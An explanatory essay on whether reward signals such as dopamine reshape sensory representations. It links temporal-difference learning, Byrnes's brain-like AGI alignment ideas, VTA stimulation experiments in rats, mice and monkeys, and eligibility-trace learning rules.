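# How reward signals reshape sensory and conceptual representations

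## What would it mean to separate values from knowledge?

Brains learn both what the world is like and which parts of it are worth pursuing. Researchers often study these kinds of learning separately, treating perception and memory as one subject and motivation and choice as another. In a living animal, both happen at once, in connected tissue and from the same events, and the signals that accompany reward spread widely through the brain. Reward might therefore change what an animal knows as well as what it wants. Experiments can test how much it does so, and the answer matters to some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who would like to build a machine whose knowledge keeps growing while its values stay fixed.

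In a hypothetical experiment, a rat is in a test chamber with one loudspeaker on the left wall and another on the right. Every few minutes the left speaker plays a tone, and two seconds later a food pellet drops into a tray. After some days the rat turns towards the left speaker when the tone starts and walks to the tray before the pellet lands. The turn suggests that the rat knows where the tone comes from, and the walk suggests that it also knows the tone predicts food and wants the food. A rat that had just eaten its fill might know the same facts but stay where it was.

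The pellet is a reward, which is an outcome that makes a learner more likely to repeat what led to it. The word also covers the internal signal the outcome triggers. The tone provides no food, but it acquires value, which is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation, object or plan will bring. Value is the rat's prediction of reward, not the reward itself, so it can be wrong.

None of this could happen unless the rat's brain registered the tone. The pattern of neural activity that stands for the tone is its representation. One neuron in the auditory cortex might fire 30 times a second for a tone of 8 kilohertz, 12 times for 7 kilohertz and hardly at all for 4. A neuron's tuning is how strongly it responds to each of a range of stimuli. Attention is the selection of some incoming information for fuller processing at the expense of the rest, as when the rat picks out the tone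 from the hum of a fan.

The world model is the part of a learner that predicts what will happen, whether or not anyone wants it to. It includes "a pellet follows the tone" and "the floor by the door is cold". The value function assigns value to the situations or plans that the world model describes.

### The reward prediction error

On the standard account, the rat learns values from its own mistakes in forecasting reward. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that the rat had predicted. In its most common form it reads:

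δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state, or situation, that the rat has just left, s′ is the state it has just entered, and r is the reward it receives in between. V(s) and V(s′) are the rat's current estimates of the value of the two states. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The error δ (delta) is positive when things turn out better than the rat predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The rat then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α (alpha) of the error, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

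Suppose a pellet is worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Each trial ends when the rat has eaten, so V(s′) is 0 at that point. On the first trial, V(tone) starts at 0. The pellet arrives, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and V(tone) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the same pellet gives an error of 0.5, and V(tone) rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the error is 0.25. After a dozen trials, V(tone) is nearly 1 and the pellet causes almost no error.

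By then the error occurs earlier, when the tone starts. Tones come rarely and without warning, so the value of the quiet chamber stays near 0. When a tone starts, no food has arrived yet, but the rat has entered a state worth 1, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the experimenter then withholds the pellet, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Many of the midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire in proportion to δ, although there is evidence that dopamine also signals other things.

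The formula takes s for granted. Before the rat can learn V(tone), its brain has to treat the tone as a state of its own, different from silence and from other tones, and the equation leaves that step out. A simple version of the value function brings the missing step into view:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + wₙxₙ(s)

Each x is the activity of one neuron when the rat is in state s, and each w is a weight that sets how much that neuron's activity adds to the total. The x's make up the representation, and the w's hold the learned values. In the simplest textbook learner, δ changes only the w's, each in proportion to how active its neuron was at the time of the surprise. Such a learner stores facts and values separately, so replacing all the w's would not affect how well the rat hears. Much of the dispute is about whether brains work anything like this.

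### Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has proposed an account of the whole brain that comes fairly close to separating values from knowledge. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 3. Two subsystems*, part of a 2022 series that Byrnes revised in January 2026, divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Evolution has fixed most of this subsystem's circuitry, which supplies reward and other training signals. Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex learns to do things useful to a squirrel, and a human's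 to do things useful to a human, mainly because their Steering Subsystems differ, since their learning algorithms are roughly similar.

Both subsystems process sensory input. For vision, the Learning Subsystem has the visual cortex and the Steering Subsystem has the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks this duplication is unavoidable, though some writers regard it as clumsy design. A mouse needs an inborn reaction to a dark shape expanding overhead, because the shape is often a bird. Nothing fixes in advance which neurons in the visual cortex, if any, will represent expanding dark shapes, so the genome cannot wire the reaction to the cortex, and the reaction needs an inborn detector.

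The rat's brainstem can likewise register a nutritious taste because evolution had time to build a detector for it, but no detector could have evolved for a particular tone from a laboratory loudspeaker. The tone exists only as a learned pattern, which the Steering Subsystem can't access directly. (Byrnes's human examples include debt, popularity and soy sauce.) The Steering Subsystem can send reward when the pellet arrives, and the learning algorithm then has to assign credit for it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward), Byrnes compares this process to a little demon that edits an agent's desires without understanding them. When reward and desire don't match, the demon adjusts the appeal of whatever the agent is thinking about, which gives learned concepts positive or negative value.

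In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning algorithms. One learns about the world from the senses and searches for good plans, while the other adjusts desires to fit reward. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact but gains no new desire, whereas someone who tries a new activity and loves it will want to do it again. The fact may still change what a person does, because decisions depend on beliefs about consequences as well as on desires.

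The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is contested. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, as opponents. They oppose it because they hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If they are right, some of what an animal knows does not come from its own experience, including its history of reward.

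The two-part picture easily leads to the idea of a neutral world model with replaceable values attached. Byrnes argues that a cortex with no Steering Subsystem could only build a world model by predicting its sensory input, and would end up with an "is" and no "ought". Values would then be something like labels on a map, which one could replace with others. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) describes a procedure based on this idea for a future AI with human-level abilities. Programmers would let the system learn about the world, find the activity pattern that stands for "human flourishing", set its value very high, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes compares this to a person who falls in love with the moon under the influence of someone they admire. Moon posters become appealing too, because the value of a thought is roughly a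 weighted sum over its parts. This is the equation for V(s) again, with concepts in place of neurons. Byrnes also raises the idea of no longer updating a system's desires after some point while it goes on learning facts.

"Neutral" is too strong a word for Byrnes's account, though. In that account, the brainstem steers a newborn's attention towards faces and speech, and a curiosity drive probably helps early learning, so the Steering Subsystem influences what the cortex learns about. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which praises Byrnes's synthesis, also recalls the essayist's own earlier proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions, measures of error that learning reduces, to train different parts of the cortex. That proposal goes further than Byrnes's account, because evolved signals would directly help form knowledge. Whether reward is one of those signals is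 a separate question.

### Three claims about reward and knowledge

Several different objections to the neutral world model tend to run together. It helps to give them names:

- The shaping claim is that reward influences which facts a learner represents and how finely.
- The mixing claim is that the same neurons or units carry both facts and values.
- The inseparability claim is that no method can hold a learner's values fixed while its knowledge changes without damaging one of them.

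Suppose the rat's auditory cortex comes to devote twice as many neurons to pitches near 8 kilohertz because the 8-kilohertz tone predicts food. The rat can now tell 8.0 from 8.1 kilohertz. Suppose also that these neurons respond only to pitch, so they would still fire exactly as they do now if the tone stopped predicting food. Then the shaping claim is true of this rat, because reward affected which pitches it hears in fine detail, but the mixing claim is false of its auditory cortex. An engineer could change the rat's values without changing how it hears. Its hearing would remain sharp around 8 kilohertz and ordinary elsewhere, so if its new values depended on telling apart two tones near 3 kilohertz, it would have to learn to distinguish them.

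In a weak sense, reward shapes the representations of almost any learner that moves. A hungry rat spends its time near the food tray and so learns more about the tray. The version worth testing is that reward can lead two rats to represent the same sounds differently. A lasting change of tuning in rats whose tones predict food would support this claim if no such change occurred in rats that heard the same tones and got the same number of pellets at unrelated times. Even then, reward might act indirectly, since a rat expecting food is more alert and moves more. A better test would control dopamine directly, either by pairing a tone with dopamine release and no food, or by blocking dopamine to see whether the change of tuning disappears. Finding that tuning changed just as much in rats that only heard the tones would be evidence against the claim.

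Suppose the auditory cortex carries value. Neuron A fires 20 times a second, plus 10 if the tone comes from the left, plus 2 for every pellet that the tone predicts. Neuron B is the same except that it loses 2 for every pellet. A left-hand tone that predicts three pellets drives A to 36, and so does a right-hand tone that predicts eight, so A's firing rate alone doesn't determine either place or value. B fires at 24 in the first case and 4 in the second. The average of A and B is 30 for any left-hand tone and 20 for any right-hand one, and their difference divided by 4 is the number of pellets. Lowering A by 6 and raising B by 6 would make the three-pellet tone worthless to the rat without changing its knowledge of where the tone comes from. Both neurons mix place and value, but the two can still be read and changed separately. Mixed neurons therefore don't rule out an edit that changes only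 value, though one may be hard to find in real populations, which are much larger and less tidy than this pair.

Testing the mixing claim requires recording the same neurons while the sound stays constant and its value varies, and again while the value stays constant and the sound varies. Sending signals to the value function is not enough for a neuron to qualify. In the equation for V(s), every x feeds into value, but in the plain textbook learner none of them encodes it. Mixing can also occur without lasting shaping. For example, hunger might strengthen a neuron's response to the tone for an hour and leave no trace. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires in a brain-like AI to form two separate but interconnected learned structures. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects a single larger structure that contains both implicitly,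 which is closer to the mixing claim. Wentworth has nonetheless proposed a plan much like Byrnes's for giving an AI a chosen goal, so someone can expect a good deal of mixing and still hope to control the AI's values.

The inseparability claim needs more care, because "hold values fixed" can mean fixing either the rat's estimates of future reward or the value it places on eating. Suppose the experimenter moves the pellets, so that food now follows the right-hand tone and never the left. V(left tone) should fall from 1 to 0, even though the rat likes food as much as before, because an estimate of future reward always depends partly on facts. Freezing V(left tone) at 1 would make the rat keep visiting an empty tray, so it wouldn't be a fair test of whether values can be separated from knowledge. A fair test holds the value of eating fixed and lets the value of each tone follow from what the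 rat now knows.

A harder case arises when new knowledge splits a concept that has a value attached to it. The rat may discover that its pellets are of two kinds, one nourishing and one mostly sawdust. Its old value was attached to "pellet", which doesn't determine whether both kinds should inherit that value or only one. This problem can arise even without mixed neurons because, as Byrnes puts it in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an agent's desires have to use concepts that the agent already has. The *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* concedes that "human flourishing" could split in the same way when an AI learns more, and that the plan gives the designers no control over what the AI would then care about.

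This is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that no method could work. The claim that values and knowledge are inseparable is a universal negative, so no neural recording could establish it. If well-designed attempts to protect a learner's values kept failing, because either the values drifted or the learning stalled, that would support the claim. An explanation of why every such attempt must fail would support it further. A single learner that kept acquiring new concepts for a long time, with its values intact and its learning unharmed, would refute it.

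## Can dopamine redraw a sensory map?

The auditory cortex contains a map of pitch. In a rat's primary auditory cortex, neurons towards the back respond best to low tones and those further forward to higher ones. Researchers chart the map by lowering a fine electrode into the cortex at many points and playing tones of different pitches and loudness levels at each one. The best frequency of the neurons at a point is the pitch that excites them at the lowest loudness. Colouring each patch of cortex by its best frequency shows how much tissue the animal devotes to each part of its hearing range.

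Researchers can use such a map to test whether reward shapes sensory representations, because the area that responds to a tone might grow when the tone predicts reward. Expecting food also brings alertness and movement, which could affect the result, so some researchers leave out the food and stimulate the ventral tegmental area (VTA) instead. This small midbrain region contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons, and its axons, the fibres that carry neurons' signals, reach much of the cortex.

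### The rat experiment of 2001

Shaowen Bao, Vincent Chan and Michael Merzenich, at the University of California, San Francisco, published an experiment of this kind in 2001 that researchers still use as a starting point. They first let rats press a bar for short bursts of current in the VTA, which showed that the rats would work for the stimulation. They set the current at the lowest level that kept a rat pressing at least once every two seconds.

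Seven rats then spent two hours a day for twenty days in a soundproofed chamber. They heard a pulsed 9-kilohertz tone paired with 100 milliseconds of VTA stimulation, which started 500 milliseconds after the tone began in four of the rats and 925 milliseconds after it began in the other three. The pairings came 12 to 28 seconds apart, for a total of about 7,000 per rat. A day after the last session, the team mapped each rat's auditory cortex under anaesthesia and compared the maps with those of six untrained rats.

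In the untrained rats, 23.4% of the primary auditory cortex responded best to pitches within 0.3 octaves of 9 kilohertz (roughly 7.3 to 11.1 kilohertz), compared with 33.4% in the trained rats. The primary area's total size stayed at about 1.2 square millimetres. The bands for neighbouring pitches, around 5.9 and 13.6 kilohertz, shrank to offset the growth, while those for more distant pitches stayed the same size. Neurons tuned near 9 kilohertz also responded to a narrower range of pitches. Responses were no faster than in untrained rats, and a tone produced no more spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire).

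A patch of cortex behind and below the primary area changed more drastically. In untrained rats it responds weakly to tones and hardly distinguishes between them. In the trained rats it responded sharply, and almost only to pitches near 9 kilohertz. The team identified it as probably part of an association area, which combines information from several senses. Its spontaneous firing, with no sound playing, had also become synchronised with that of the 9-kilohertz zone in the primary area. The two zones usually lay more than a millimetre apart, and the cortex between them did not join in. (This comparison used only three trained rats and four untrained ones.)

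The team ran three controls. Four rats heard the tone without stimulation, and two received stimulation without the tone. Neither treatment changed the map significantly. Three more rats went through the full pairing, but half an hour before each session they were injected with two drugs that together block both main families of dopamine receptor, D1 and D2. Their maps looked like those of untrained rats, with 18.1% of the area tuned near 9 kilohertz.

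The groups are small, and a test of stimulation alone in two rats could easily miss a moderate effect. The main result, a rise of ten percentage points, is only just statistically significant by the usual test, with a standard error (a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance) of about 4.5 points. The difference between pairing with and without the dopamine blockers is more convincing, at about 15 points with a standard error of about 2.6. Results from the four rats that only heard the tone suggest that thousands of repetitions don't enlarge the area of an adult rat's auditory cortex that responds to a tone, although exposure alone does reshape the maps of very young rodents.

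Another experiment tested whether the order of events mattered. Three rats heard a 4-kilohertz tone half a second before each burst of stimulation and a 9-kilohertz tone half a second after it. Twenty days later, the territory for 4 kilohertz had grown and the territory for 9 kilohertz had shrunk. The association area had become tuned to 4 kilohertz but not to 9.

This is the best evidence in the experiment that a tone's effect on the map depended on whether it predicted the stimulation. Both tones came equally often and equally close to the stimulation, in the same animals. If the current had only briefly woken the rats, the tone that came just afterwards should have gained the most territory, but it lost territory. The loss is harder to interpret than the gain because the team reported it as a share of all the cortex that responded to tones. In the earlier group, this total had grown by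 about a quarter as the association area began responding to tones. If the total also grew here, a patch of unchanged size would make up a smaller share of it.

### Was dopamine responsible?

An electrode in the VTA excites whatever neurons lie near its tip, and many of them don't release dopamine. The case for dopamine in the 2001 experiment therefore depends on the three rats that received dopamine blockers. Those drugs acted on the whole body, so they may have prevented the map from changing directly, by acting in the auditory cortex, or indirectly, by making the stimulation less rewarding or the rats more sluggish.

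Bao, Chan and Merzenich also raised the possibility that dopamine started the process and another chemical finished it, since the VTA connects to other centres that release chemicals widely across the cortex, including the main source of cortical acetylcholine. They doubted that acetylcholine explained much of their result, because earlier work had found that pairing a tone with stimulation of the acetylcholine source enlarged the territory of neighbouring pitches, whereas VTA stimulation in their own study shrank it.

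More than twenty years later, Bayazitov, Teubner and colleagues (2024) reported a more selective experiment in *Sound-evoked adenosine release in cooperation with neuromodulatory circuits permits auditory cortical plasticity*. They used mice whose VTA dopamine neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, and shone blue light on these neurons' axons in the auditory cortex while playing a 9.8-kilohertz tone. Using a microscope, they followed the same cells before and after the pairings. Ten pairings, half a minute apart, shifted the tuning of 199 cells towards 9.8 kilohertz on average, and the shift appeared in each of the three mice.

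The team also tested whether the mice heard better, which Bao, Chan and Merzenich had not done. A mouse startles less at a loud noise if it notices a small change in sound just beforehand. The researchers played a steady 16.4-kilohertz tone, lowered its pitch slightly for 80 milliseconds and then played a burst of noise. The smallest change that reliably reduced the startle measured how finely the mouse could tell pitches apart. After ten pairings of light with a 16.4-kilohertz tone, that threshold fell by about 70% in seven mice, while the startle to noise alone stayed the same. When the researchers used electrical stimulation instead of light, pairing it with an 8.2-kilohertz tone did not improve pitch discrimination near 16.4 kilohertz, so the benefit was specific to the trained pitch.

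Bayazitov and colleagues also proposed that dopamine promotes changes in the cortex by reducing the release of adenosine, a chemical that holds those changes back. In awake adult mice, sound triggers adenosine release from axons that carry signals from the thalamus, the relay station for hearing. Pairing sound with light stimulation of dopamine neurons briefly cut that release by about half. In mice engineered to produce extra adenosine in the auditory thalamus, the same light and tones did not change tuning or hearing. Because these mice also received the light, its warmth is unlikely to explain the changes seen in other mice.

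Some doubt about dopamine's role remains even here. Spikes that begin in an axon can travel back to the cell body and out along its other branches, so the light may also have released dopamine in other regions. *Optogenetic stimulation of the VTA modulates a frequency-specific gain of thalamocortical inputs* (Brunk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) gives this backward travel as one reason for not stimulating axons in the cortex. Some dopamine neurons also release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical. Bayazitov and colleagues found that stimulation no longer lowered adenosine when they blocked D2-type receptors, while blocking D1 receptors made no difference, but they did not measure tuning in these drug tests.

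The timing also differs from the 2001 experiment, because the light came on before the tone. This doesn't contradict the finding that a tone played after stimulation loses territory, because each train of light lasted a full second and the tone sounded during it. In the 2001 experiment, the current stopped about 400 milliseconds before the later tone began. Nobody has shown which timings make a tone gain territory and which make it lose territory.

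### What changes inside the auditory cortex

*Ventral tegmental area activation promotes firing precision and strength through circuit inhibition* (Lou, Luo and colleagues, 2014) may help to explain why the later tone lost out. Lou and colleagues recorded from inside 13 neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and played noise half a second after VTA stimulation began, the same delay as for the later tone in 2001. The average response fell from 2.5 spikes to 1.2, and its duration from 40 milliseconds to 15. The remaining spikes came closer together. In 8 of the 13 neurons, a wave of inhibition cut the response short. A sound that excites cortical neurons less may be less likely to strengthen its connections. The effect was gone when they played the noise alone 15 to 30 seconds later, so it is a passing change in responsiveness rather than learning.

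Brunk and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects and where in the cortex they arise. The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down, and most signals from the thalamus arrive in layers III and IV. The team gave 12 gerbils a light-sensitive protein in the VTA and kept only animals that would press a lever more than 50 times a minute for the light. Under anaesthesia, each gerbil then heard 400 tones in seven and a half minutes, all paired with light. Responses in the deep layers Vb and VIa grew, and at each site's preferred pitch they stayed larger for up to 45 minutes. Layers III and IV barely changed. More than half an hour after the light, the tuning of layers I and II had sharpened.

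On this evidence, VTA activity leaves the main route for incoming sound mostly unchanged and strengthens a side route through the deep layers. But Bayazitov and colleagues found their tuning shifts in layers III and IV. They tracked the preferred pitch of single cells in awake mice after pairing a single tone, whereas Brunk and colleagues added up the electrical currents of whole layers in anaesthetised gerbils after pairing every tone. Because Brunk and colleagues treated all pitches alike, their experiment couldn't show one pitch gaining territory from another. The protein also entered VTA neurons that don't release dopamine, although the team argued that such long-lasting effects suggest dopamine was involved.

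### Beyond hearing

Timing also matters in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and choice. In *Phasic activation of ventral tegmental neurons increases response and pattern similarity*, Iwashita stimulated a visual area of awake mice with an electrode and monitored 50 to 80 cells per mouse in a frontal area that some anatomists count as prefrontal. One group received the visual-cortex pulse half a second before a burst in the VTA, once a minute for half an hour. Another group received the pulse 45 seconds after the burst, and two more groups each received only one of the two kinds of stimulation.

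Two hours later, the cells' response to the visual-cortex pulse had grown most in the group with the half-second gap. Only in that group had the response also become more repeatable. Iwashita measured this by treating each response as a list of numbers, one per cell, and calculating the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the same cells respond in the same proportions both times, however strong the overall response, and it falls as the pattern changes. A region that is forming a stable representation should show a more repeatable pattern. The "visual" input was a train of electrical pulses, not something the mice saw, so the experiment tests how one cortical area comes to respond to another and provides little evidence about how a mouse represents a real image. Blocking D1 receptors halved a slow calcium signal that followed each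 VTA burst, but blocking D2 receptors did not. This is the reverse of what Bayazitov and colleagues saw with adenosine. The two findings come from different regions and measurements, and the 2001 experiment can't help reconcile them because its rats received both blockers at once.

Monkeys provide the clearest test of whether stimulation improves perception of something the animal is ignoring. In *Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates*, Arsenault and Vanduffel (2019) implanted electrodes in the VTA of two macaques. In one monkey, they confirmed that nearby neurons fired more for pictures that were more likely to be followed by juice. The monkeys did a hard colour task, judging whether a tiny square was more red or more blue. Meanwhile, a faint, noisy pattern of stripes appeared elsewhere on the screen, on the left or the right, tilted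 in one of two directions. The researchers paired VTA stimulation with only one of the four combinations of side and tilt.

After the pairing, brain scans showed a stronger response to the paired tilt on the paired side, most clearly in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a region in the middle stages of visual processing. A computer program could now identify the tilt from activity there, which it could not do before. The monkeys did equally well on the colour task whichever stripes appeared, so they were probably not shifting their attention to the paired ones.

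A second experiment used moving dots. During pairing, only 2% of the dots moved together, upwards or downwards, and stimulation accompanied one direction on one side of the screen. Before and after, the monkeys reported the direction of stronger and weaker motion with an eye movement. An animal might score differently on such a test because it sees better or because it has come to favour one answer. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. If H is the proportion of upward trials on which the monkey answers "up", F is the proportion of downward trials on which it also answers "up", and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve, then:

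d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures sensitivity and c measures bias. Suppose a monkey starts with H = 0.60 and F = 0.40, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of 0. If it only develops a preference for answering "up", H might rise to 0.70 and F to 0.51. Then d′ stays at about 0.5, but c drops to about −0.27. If it instead gets better at seeing the motion, H might rise to 0.70 while F falls to 0.30, which doubles d′ and leaves c at 0.

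In the real monkeys, both sensitivity and the tendency to report the paired direction increased on the paired side relative to the unpaired side in all six rounds of the experiment. The monkeys hadn't practised the motion task during the pairing sessions and had got worse on the unpaired side, so part of the effect of stimulation may have been to prevent a loss. The improvement was also small, and only two monkeys were tested. Arsenault and Vanduffel left open whether dopamine alone was responsible, since their electrodes, like those used in 2001, could not stimulate only one type of cell.

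### From stimulation to reward

None of these procedures closely resembles an ordinary reward. By the twentieth day, a rat in the 2001 experiment had good reason to expect stimulation after the tone. If food had followed the tone instead, the reward prediction error would by then have moved from the food to the tone. But the electrode drove the dopamine neurons at full strength each time, a difference that Bao, Chan and Merzenich acknowledged. Their pulses also came at 100 per second, about twice the rate that Iwashita gives for natural bursts in dopamine neurons. Murris, Arsenault and Vanduffel (2020), in *Frequency- and State-Dependent Network Effects of Electrical Stimulation*, note that VTA stimulation has had different and sometimes opposite effects on behaviour, depending on its frequency, strength and pulse width. Natural reward might therefore change a map much less than the electrode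 did, or only for a short period early in learning.

With that limit, the results support the claim that reward signals shape sensory representations. Animals that encountered the same sounds or images came to represent them differently depending on VTA activity at the time, and in mice and monkeys this activity also affected which stimuli they could tell apart. The evidence that dopamine neurons contribute is strong for the auditory cortex, where experiments with blocking drugs and selective light stimulation agree, and weaker for the monkeys. How often everyday rewards have the same effect, and whether sensory learning needs them, are separate questions.

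These experiments give little support to the mixing claim. The macaques' bias shows that pairing changed what they favoured as well as what they could see, but different neurons may have carried the two changes. In the rats, the enlarged 9-kilohertz territory was still there a day later under anaesthesia, when the animals could hardly have been wanting anything, but the same would be true if its neurons carried only pitch. To find out whether they also carried value, someone would have to keep playing the tone without stimulation until the rats stopped caring about it, and then map the cortex again. Even if the territory shrank, the result would be hard to interpret, because Arsenault and Vanduffel cite work on rodents in which enlarged representations faded while the improvement in perception lasted. The experiments don't test the inseparability claim, because no one tried to hold an animal's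 values fixed while its knowledge changed.

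## How does a reward signal reach the right synapses?

Axons from the VTA spread through much of the cortex, so the stimulation in the 2001 experiment probably released dopamine near neurons tuned to many different pitches. Yet the area of cortex that responded to the paired tone grew, while the areas that responded to nearby pitches shrank. The effect of an ordinary reward is even harder to explain, because the reward also arrives late. The rat in the test chamber hears its tone two seconds before the pellet drops. By then the neurons that responded to the tone may have gone quiet, while others respond to the rattle of the pellet in the tray. The reward signal has to change a small number of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, and leave the rest alone, even though it arrives late and reaches much of the cortex.

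Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The brain has to connect the reward with something that happened earlier, and it has to single out the few synapses that contributed to the reward from the many that were active at the time.

### The three-factor rule

On the classic Hebbian account of learning, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes when the neurons on either side of it are active together. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review theories that add a third requirement. In these theories, joint activity doesn't change the synapse's strength by itself. It leaves a temporary chemical mark, the eligibility trace, and the strength changes only if a further signal arrives before the mark has faded. For a brief reward signal, the rule is:

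Δw = η · e · δ

Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η (eta) is a learning rate, e is what remains of the trace, and δ is the reward prediction error. If joint activity sets the trace to 1, it falls to exp(−t/τ) after t seconds, where the time constant τ (tau) sets how fast it fades. The simple learner described earlier used δ only to adjust the weights that turn a representation into a value. If the rule also governs synapses inside the sensory cortex, δ can change the representation itself.

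With a time constant of one second, η = 0.1 and δ = 1, a synapse active half a second before the signal has a trace of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, so it strengthens by about 0.061. A synapse active two seconds before, like those that carried the rat's tone, strengthens by about 0.014. A synapse that becomes active only after the signal has no trace when the signal arrives, so it does not change. If the reward had been disappointing, with δ = −1, the first synapse would have weakened by about 0.061.

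The right time constant for a synapse's trace depends on what the animal is learning. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk and gets it on the third try. If the three attempts came 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds before the milk, a time constant of one second leaves their traces at 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61 of their initial strength, so the successful reach gets most of the credit. With a time constant of ten seconds, the traces are at 0.78, 0.86 and 0.95, and the baby learns the failures almost as well as the success. With a tenth of a second, even the last trace has fallen below 0.01. From this reasoning, theorists predicted traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions.

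The rule predicts no change for the tone that followed VTA stimulation in 2001, so it doesn't explain why that tone lost cortical area. Competition between pitches might explain the loss, but a single paired tone took area only from nearby pitches, and the tone that lost area was more than an octave from the one that gained it. A dip in dopamine below its usual level after each burst would also explain the loss, because δ would then be negative while the later tone was playing. But this dip is an extra assumption about the signal that isn't part of the rule.

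### Evidence for eligibility traces

For decades, eligibility traces were mainly theoretical. According to *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*, researchers first demonstrated them in insects, and later in isolated tissue from the mammalian striatum, hippocampus and cortex. In the striatum experiment, which Gerstner and colleagues review, Yagishita and colleagues activated single synapses and stimulated dopamine fibres at various times relative to that activity. The synapses grew if dopamine came during the activity or up to a second after it, but not if it came two seconds before or four seconds after. This timing is close to what theorists had predicted.

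The process is more complicated in the cortex, where sensory maps are found. In *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, He, Huertas and colleagues (2015) stimulated two separate sets of fibres leading to the same neuron in slices of mouse visual and prefrontal cortex. (LTP and LTD, long-term potentiation and depression, are the lasting strengthening and weakening of synapses.) One set was active 10 milliseconds before the neuron fired, an order that favours strengthening, and the other 10 milliseconds after, which favours weakening. Two hundred pairings in 20 seconds changed neither pathway on their own. A ten-second puff of noradrenaline after the pairings strengthened the first pathway, and a puff of serotonin weakened the second. Neither chemical affected the other pathway or fibres that had not gone through the pairings.

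The two traces also faded at different speeds. Delaying the noradrenaline by five seconds roughly halved the strengthening, and delaying it by ten seconds abolished it. The trace for weakening was gone within five seconds. In other slices, He and colleagues used light to make the tissue release its own noradrenaline or serotonin. This release changed the synapses when it came after the pairings but not when it came before them, as the three-factor rule predicts. This finding also makes the 2001 result more puzzling, because no synapse in these slices weakened just from being active after the signal.

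He and colleagues then simulated a network of 100 neurons in which reward changes each connection by the difference between its two traces. The network received a brief stimulus, followed a second later by reward. At first its activity died away quickly, and when the reward arrived, the trace for strengthening was larger than the trace for weakening because it fades more slowly. The connections grew, so the activity lasted longer on later trials. Once the activity lasted nearly until the reward, the two traces were equal when the reward arrived, so learning stopped even though the reward signal was as strong as ever. In the standard account, learning stops because δ shrinks to zero. The model works only if the trace for weakening reaches a higher maximum than the trace for strengthening, which He and colleagues assumed and did not measure.

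These experiments show that cortical synapses can respond to a late signal, but they leave open whether that signal is reward. Dopamine strengthened synapses in the prefrontal slices but had no effect in the visual cortex slices. Noradrenaline may signal surprise, and Gerstner and colleagues write the third factor in a general form so that it can stand for surprise or novelty as well as reward. They also describe hippocampal work by Brzosko and colleagues in which pairing alone weakened synapses, but dopamine up to a minute later turned the weakening into strengthening, reversing a change rather than permitting one. So a single equation with one δ and one time constant is at best a rough guide to how synapses change across the brain.

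### Feedback from the chosen action

A trace helps bridge the delay before a reward but does little to single out the right synapses. While the tone plays, the rat also hears the fan, sees the wall and feels the floor, all of which leave fresh traces. Over many trials the coincidences should average out, since the fan also hums when no food comes, but with millions of synapses that could take a very long time.

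Roelfsema and Van Ooyen (2005), in *Attention-gated reinforcement learning of internal representations for classification*, proposed that attention limits which synapses a reward signal can change. In their model, activity passes from sensory units through a hidden layer to output units, one for each possible response, and one output unit wins. The winning unit then sends feedback to the hidden units that helped activate it, while a signal that depends on the reward goes to the whole network. Synapses change only where the feedback arrives, and the reward signal determines whether the response becomes more or less likely next time.

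*Neural Decoders Using Reinforcement Learning in Brain Machine Interfaces*, a technical review of ways to control devices with brain signals, gives the equations. When a single output wins, the change in a connection from a sensory unit to a hidden unit comes to:

Δw = η · x · y(1 − y) · f(δ) · v

Here x and y are the activity of the sensory and hidden units, f(δ) is a function of the prediction error, and v is the strength of the hidden unit's connection to the winning output. Suppose η = 0.1, x = 1, y = 0.5 and f(δ) = 1. A hidden unit with v = 0.8 contributed strongly to the choice, and its input connection grows by 0.02. If another hidden unit is equally active, perhaps because of the fan, but has no connection to the chosen response, then v = 0 and its input connection doesn't change. After a disappointing result, with f(δ) = −1, the first unit's input connection shrinks by 0.02. If a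 hidden unit inhibits the chosen response, its v is negative, so the signs of these changes flip.

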